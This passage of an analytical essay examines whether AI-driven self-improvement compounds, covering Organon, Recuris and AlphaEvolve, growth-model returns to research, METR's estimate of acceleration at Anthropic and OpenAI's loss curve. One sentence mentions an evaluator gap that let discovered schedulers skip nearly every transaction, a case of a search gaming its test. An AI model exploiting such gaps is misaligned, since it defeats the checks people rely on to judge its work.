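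Some newer systems can make such changes themselves. EvoX evolves its rules for choosing parents, varying them and selecting the examples in each prompt. Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Organon* that this is still too narrow, because the obstacle may lie in a part the system cannot change. Their system from Huawei, also called Organon, lets an AI agent revise almost everything around the base model, including its memory, diagnostic tools and the way it decides on revisions.

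Organon alternates between searching and revising how it searches. The agent chooses how many candidates to test before its next review, and worker agents write the candidates. The agent then examines the results and decides whether to continue, stop or change the procedure. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of a search that keeps developing one family of programs for smaller and smaller gains. The agent could write a tool that measures the effort and progress in each family, then use those figures to choose different parents. If the change doesn't help, the agent can remove it without losing the programs found so far.

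Organon did better than the competing search systems on all ten tasks from a set of past programming contests. Its average score on the hidden test cases was 20.5% higher than EvoX's. It also won on three of four GPU kernel tasks, by a factor of up to 1.67.

The 20.5% comes from comparing two complete systems, so self-revision may account for only part of it. Organon's workers are agents with tools, and they might write better programs even under a fixed procedure. The budget also counts only attempts to produce a candidate, which leaves out the agent's reviews and revisions between searches. Each attempt by an agent can also use many more tokens than a single reply from a model.

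Organon's revisions take effect within a single task, but a lasting improvement would have to carry over to the next one. In their survey of self-improvement research, Chen and colleagues describe "scientific amnesia", in which a system's results improve from one project to the next but it accumulates no knowledge of method. They note that changes to the scaffold can accumulate indefinitely, while weight updates made during use last only for a session. They also cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example of an agent that rewrites its own code.

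*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Recuris, a system that improves the memory of AI agents carrying out long tasks and keeps the improvements. A second agent studies failed tasks and proposes changes to the first agent's memory, which can be new skills or new rules for tracking progress and deciding when to use a skill. The system adopts a change only if it fixes the failed tasks and doesn't worsen results on a separate set. On a test of retail customer service, the share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completed rose from 58.3% to 76.1%. Yu and colleagues report that the improved memory also helps on other tasks and with other models. AlphaEvolve could in principle keep a similar record of which approaches work, although Recuris itself doesn't search for programs.

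The table shows what each system leaves to people.

| System | What it can change | What stays fixed | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Instructions in its prompts | Search algorithm, evaluator, base model | Worse results without it on matrix multiplication |
| EvoX | Choice of parents, variation and examples | The rest of the search, evaluator, base model | Ranking depends on the task and budget |
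| Organon | Nearly all of the scaffold | Starting program, evaluator, number of attempts | 20.5% above EvoX on ten contest tasks |
| Recuris | The agent's memory and the rules for using it | Base model, tools, method of improvement | Better in 35 of 37 pairings of model and benchmark |

None of these systems can rewrite the evaluator that measures success. Organon can add its own diagnostic tests, but the original evaluator's scores still determine which program wins.

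### How the developers describe the feedback

In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that the feedback loops for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve took months. That is consistent with the ways AlphaEvolve's discoveries were feeding back into it. A new scheduling rule can save computing time as soon as it is deployed, but the base model improves only when a new version of Gemini is released, and new chips take even longer.

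A year later, Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve as a core component of Google's infrastructure. They gave no new estimate of how long the feedback takes or how much it adds. The closest figure is the two days it took to discover the cache policies, which doesn't measure how long a discovery takes to help a later search. They predicted that the next breakthroughs would come from algorithms that can "learn, evolve and optimize themselves", but didn't say whether AlphaEvolve's discoveries had changed its own search algorithm.

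## Whether the gains compound

Google's scheduling rule recovers 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources, and its tile rule cuts Gemini's training time by 1%. If AI research benefited fully from both, the two gains would add up to 1.7% more computing for the same budget. The true figure is probably lower, because the scheduling rule does little for the accelerator chips that train models.

### How many days of progress 1.7% is worth

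AI improves quickly without AlphaEvolve, so the fair comparison is with the ordinary pace. Researchers often express that pace as training efficiency, meaning how much less computation it takes each year to train a model of the same ability. If efficiency grows by a factor of G a year, a one-off gain of g is worth

365 × ln(1 + g) / ln(G) days

At a threefold improvement each year, 1.7% is worth 365 × 0.0169 / 1.099, or about six days.

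The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64. Anson Ho, who co-wrote that paper, now guesses tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Other methods give very different estimates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model falls.

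| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain | Value of a 1.7% saving |
|---|---|---|
| Small training runs with public methods | 1.9-fold | 10 days |
| The first stage of training, 2024 paper | 3-fold | 6 days |
| All training, Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 3 days |
| Catching up with an existing model | 60-fold | 1.5 days |

The faster AI improves in general, the less a fixed saving matters. The yearly figures are all uncertain, because companies rarely publish how much computation they used. In an absurd example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the computation, which works out to a 244-million-fold improvement per year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also puts the gain at about threefold a year, but for running models rather than training them.

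A 1.7% saving on computing could still be worth a lot of money. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spends on computing at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, so the saving would come to about $680 million a year. But that spending quadruples annually, which means it grows by 1.7% every four or five days.

If a company found a gain of this size every month, after a year the same budget would buy 1.017¹² = 1.22 times as much computing, equal to 67 days of progress at the threefold rate. To produce a threefold improvement by itself, the search would have to find a 9.6% gain every month. A steady 1.7% a month would only be stacking, because the twelfth gain would be no larger and no quicker to find than the first.

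### When each gain makes the next one larger

Suppose each round of search increases the computing that a budget buys by g. Two things have changed by the next round. The search has more computing, which multiplies its yield by (1 + g)ᵇ. If b is 1, doubling the computing doubles the gain, and if b is 0, extra computing doesn't help at all. The easiest finds have also gone, which multiplies the yield by d, a number below 1. The next gain is therefore

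g × (1 + g)ᵇ × d

This is an illustration, since nobody has measured b or d for AlphaEvolve. With g at 1.7% and b at 1, the extra computing makes the next gain 1.017 times as large. If d is below 1 / 1.017, or about 0.983, the loss of easy finds outweighs this increase and the gains shrink.

If d is 0.95, for example, the first three gains are 1.70%, 1.64% and 1.59%. The gains keep shrinking, and the total levels off at about 51% more computing than the same budget bought at the start. If the extra computing had not helped the search, the total would have levelled off at about 40%.

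A b of 1 is also optimistic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which computing for experiments and researchers' labour matter about equally, so doubling the computing alone makes discovery 41% faster and b is 0.5. On a single problem, b may be lower still, since doubling the number of fresh samples improved the best score by at most 4% in tests by Oved and colleagues. But b could be close to 1 if the extra computing goes to new problems that already have evaluators.

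| Gain per round | b | Gains shrink if d is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 1 | 0.983 |
| 1.7% | 0.5 | 0.992 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.833 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.913 |

Small gains bring little progress in themselves, and they can compound only if the next find is at most slightly harder. Even if finds never got harder (d = 1), gains of this size would compound slowly. With b at 1, it would take about 30 rounds before each gain was twice as large as the first, or two and a half years at one round a month.

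If AlphaEvolve kept working on the same Gemini kernel, a second 23% speedup would save about 0.8% of training time, compared with 1% for the first, so d would be about 0.8. Moving to a kernel that nobody has tuned would raise d again. d therefore stays near 1 only with a steady supply of new targets, and most of the disagreement about a ceiling is about that supply.

This test also has a qualitative version, based on an older distinction that Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. Weak self-improvement works within a fixed method and meets diminishing returns, while in strong self-improvement the mechanism that makes the improvements also gets better. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang say no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong kind. AlphaEvolve running on a fixed Gemini is mostly weak self-improvement. Google as a whole is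 harder to classify, because each new Gemini improves the mechanism, but people train it and most of its improvement has causes other than AlphaEvolve.

### Returns to research in the growth models

Economists state the condition more carefully in their growth models, where the difficulty of finding further improvements depends on how much progress has already been made. The models represent this with one parameter, r, the returns to research. As Epoch AI defines it, r is 1 if doubling cumulative research effort doubles training efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency.

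Suppose AI does all the research, so that research effort per month rises in step with efficiency. If r is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes four times as much effort as the last, but research is only twice as fast, so the doubling takes twice as long. If r is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much effort, and at twice the speed it takes 0.71 times as long. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. The earlier formula gives the same result if b is 1 and d is (1 + g)^(−1/r). With g at 1.7%, d is 0.967 when r is 0.5, 0.992 when r is 2, and 0.983, the threshold, when r is 1.

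Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a post for the research group Forethought, gives the common way to estimate r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of inputs to research

According to Epoch AI, published estimates fall on both sides of 1, with wide uncertainty. They are also based on efficiency tripling each year. If Ho's newer guess of tenfold growth is right, efficiency is growing 2.1 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, and an estimate of 0.8 should be about 1.7. That correction alone would make an acceleration look likely.

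A second correction goes the other way, because small training runs can understate how much an innovation helps in larger ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold rise in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time in small training runs and found that these explained less than a factor of 10. They estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested contributed less than another factor of 10. Much of the rest came from innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶.

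If most measured progress came from training a few good ideas at larger and larger scale, then growth in computing produced gains that have been credited to research effort. Estimates of r would then be too high for a case where AI speeds up research but the supply of chips barely grows. Ho thinks this computing bottleneck is probably strong. Given both corrections, Ho now considers a runaway acceleration less likely than before but doesn't rule it out.

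Davidson accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and computing power doesn't grow much in that time. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, an apparent gain of 3.3-fold. A fairer test is to train a model with the 2026 methods but only the 10²⁵ operations used in 2025. The 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, so the gain is 2.5-fold.

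This modest correction lowers the growth rate of efficiency on a logarithmic scale by about a quarter. That would be enough to reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.9, which is below the threshold. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the measurements needed to determine the size of the effect.

AlphaEvolve contributes little to these estimates, which cover all of AI software research, including better data and new model designs. A faster kernel or a better scheduling rule lets the same hardware perform more operations in a given time, but a training run still needs just as many. The gain would therefore count as more computing, not as higher algorithmic efficiency.

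### Whether the ceiling is low

The simplest argument for a low ceiling is Amdahl's law, because each target takes up only a small part of the total time. Gemini's matrix multiplication kernel, for example, accounts for about 5% of training time. But training has many parts, and if AlphaEvolve or a similar system made every one of them 1.23 times as fast, the gain would be worth 69 days of progress at the threefold rate, or 33 days at the tenfold rate. That is much more than six days, but a company can get this gain only once, and a second round would start from code that the first had already improved.

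Patel and Han attribute about three times as much of the efficiency gain to better data as to better models. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, and their tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions, so the split may differ for a model like Gemini. Google hasn't reported using AlphaEvolve on training data, but in principle a search could evolve the code that filters and mixes it, scoring each version by training a small model on the resulting data.

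But small models may be a bad guide to what works in large ones. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". AlphaEvolve's search for activation functions ran into this problem. The work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that small tests can also reject ideas that would have worked at large scale. The unreliability of small tests seems to be a more serious limit than Amdahl's law, because a company can tune hundreds of kernels in parallel but can't train hundreds of full-sized models to find out which idea works.

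Some targets are also close to the best possible already, such as plain matrix multiplication on TPUs, where neither MaxKernel nor human experts gained more than 3%. But the targets keep changing, because a new TPU or model design needs new kernels that nobody has tuned yet. Better base models can also find further gains on old targets, as Gemini 3 Pro did with Magellan's inlining rule, though the gain was only 0.61%. New hardware therefore lets gains keep stacking, but it isn't enough to make them compound.

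Chen and colleagues call evaluators the one bottleneck that recurs in every kind of self-improvement they surveyed. Language models could take over much of the work of writing them. By May 2026, Claude was reportedly writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted, and a model that can write production software should be able to write a script that times a kernel. Zhang and colleagues mention the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which improves its evaluators and its agents together, in alternating periods so that the standard isn't constantly changing.

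Writing the script is easier, though, than closing gaps like the one that let schedulers skip nearly every transaction. If one model writes both the candidate and the test, the same oversight may appear in both. Chen and colleagues point to an earlier problem, deciding what is worth evaluating. This is easy for kernels, because engineers can measure where a training run spends its time and start with the slowest part. AI-written evaluators should therefore help most with infrastructure, where each gain is small, and least with research ideas, where a gain might be large.

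Deployment can take years for a chip circuit, but such delays limit the speed of the feedback more than its eventual size. The interval between models may also be getting shorter. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). All four belong to the same generation, though, so they don't show that new generations are arriving faster.

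Saved engineering time can also benefit research sooner than a new chip can. OpenAI has published enough of its work on Codex, its coding agent, for outsiders to measure part of this effect. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. This is evidence that AI makes engineers more productive, but Codex is a general agent, and the measure tracks effort rather than value. In Cotra's model, the speed of discovery grows only with the square root of research labour, so freeing 1% more labour would make discovery about 0.5% faster.

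The case for a low ceiling on the gains is strong for kernels and schedulers but much weaker for AI research in general. The arguments against a low ceiling mostly rely on better models and general-purpose agents, which might speed up progress a great deal without evolutionary search.

### What Google reports about its own pace

Google has used AlphaEvolve in production for longer than anyone else, so it is the natural place to look for an effect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that some components of the work are becoming automatic while people remain involved. Decrypt, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), adds that Google's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more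 computing and organisational investment.

Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International, which reported the interview, describes this as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors. The article also says AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated guidance or contributions from people.

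Both statements could be true, though they sound contradictory. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs ever more research effort to keep its index rising at the same rate. AI could be supplying much of that effort, and so be a major factor in recent gains, while the rate stayed the same. Kavukcuoglu may also have been using the term more loosely than the safety report does. The report is better evidence on compounding because it concerns the rate of progress, whereas even a large contribution from AI is compatible with stacking.

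### The doubling at Anthropic

The clearest claim of acceleration comes from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, which sent staff to work inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), progress on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

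If this is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reasons as follows:

1. A model's ability depends on training efficiency and on the amount of computing. If computing grows no faster than before, efficiency has to grow two to three times as fast for total progress to double.
2. Efficiency gains need both labour and computing for experiments. With the two equally important, a two- to threefold speedup takes the square of that in labour, or four to nine times as much.
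3. Faster progress uses up easy finds faster, so the labour needed rises further over time, perhaps to ten times the old amount.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold from their internal models, which is consistent with this. Cotra argues that better models will speed up researchers further, so the acceleration could compound. In the formula, this corresponds to a large g, so finds can become much harder before progress slows. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as a central conclusion that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent this compounding.

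Outsiders can't check that conclusion, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A rival explanation uses only public data. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on the capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the speedup. Anthropic's progress also doubled in speed once, but in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-time benefit from training models to reason, a year later than OpenAI did. If so, the index would keep rising at its new, faster rate, whereas compounding would make it speed up again. One year of data is too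 little to tell which is happening.

### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI published how well 13 of its base models since GPT-3.5 predict text from its own codebase, before any later training. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that come next. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability of the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and has risen by about 17% a year since.

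The ratio looks large partly because the earlier period was flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later stages of training. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't rely on AI having helped. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once and used the computing it had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released near the bend in the curve as two years of research coming to fruition together.

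There is also some doubt about the measurements. OpenAI admits that the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact. Broader measures of ability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. A sudden fall in loss shows that base models are improving quickly, but it doesn't show whether AI caused the improvement.

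### Why the effect of evolutionary search is invisible

A capability index or a loss curve reflects everything a laboratory changed, including its chips, data, staff and coding agents as well as any programs a search discovered. METR's 80% figure covers all kinds of AI help, most of which probably comes from agents that write code and run experiments. The OpenAI data do not record how the company found its improvements.

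The expected effect is also too small to detect. If efficiency triples in a year, a one-off saving of 1.7% raises the factor from 3.00 to 3.05, while METR's interval for Anthropic's speedup runs from 1.5 to 2.8. An evolutionary search could save many times the resources it uses without a detectable effect on figures like these.

Google reported no significant acceleration 17 months after it announced AlphaEvolve. This is the closest thing to a test, and it counts against large compounding gains from the system so far. It doesn't rule out small ones, because nobody outside Google knows how fast Gemini would have improved without AlphaEvolve.
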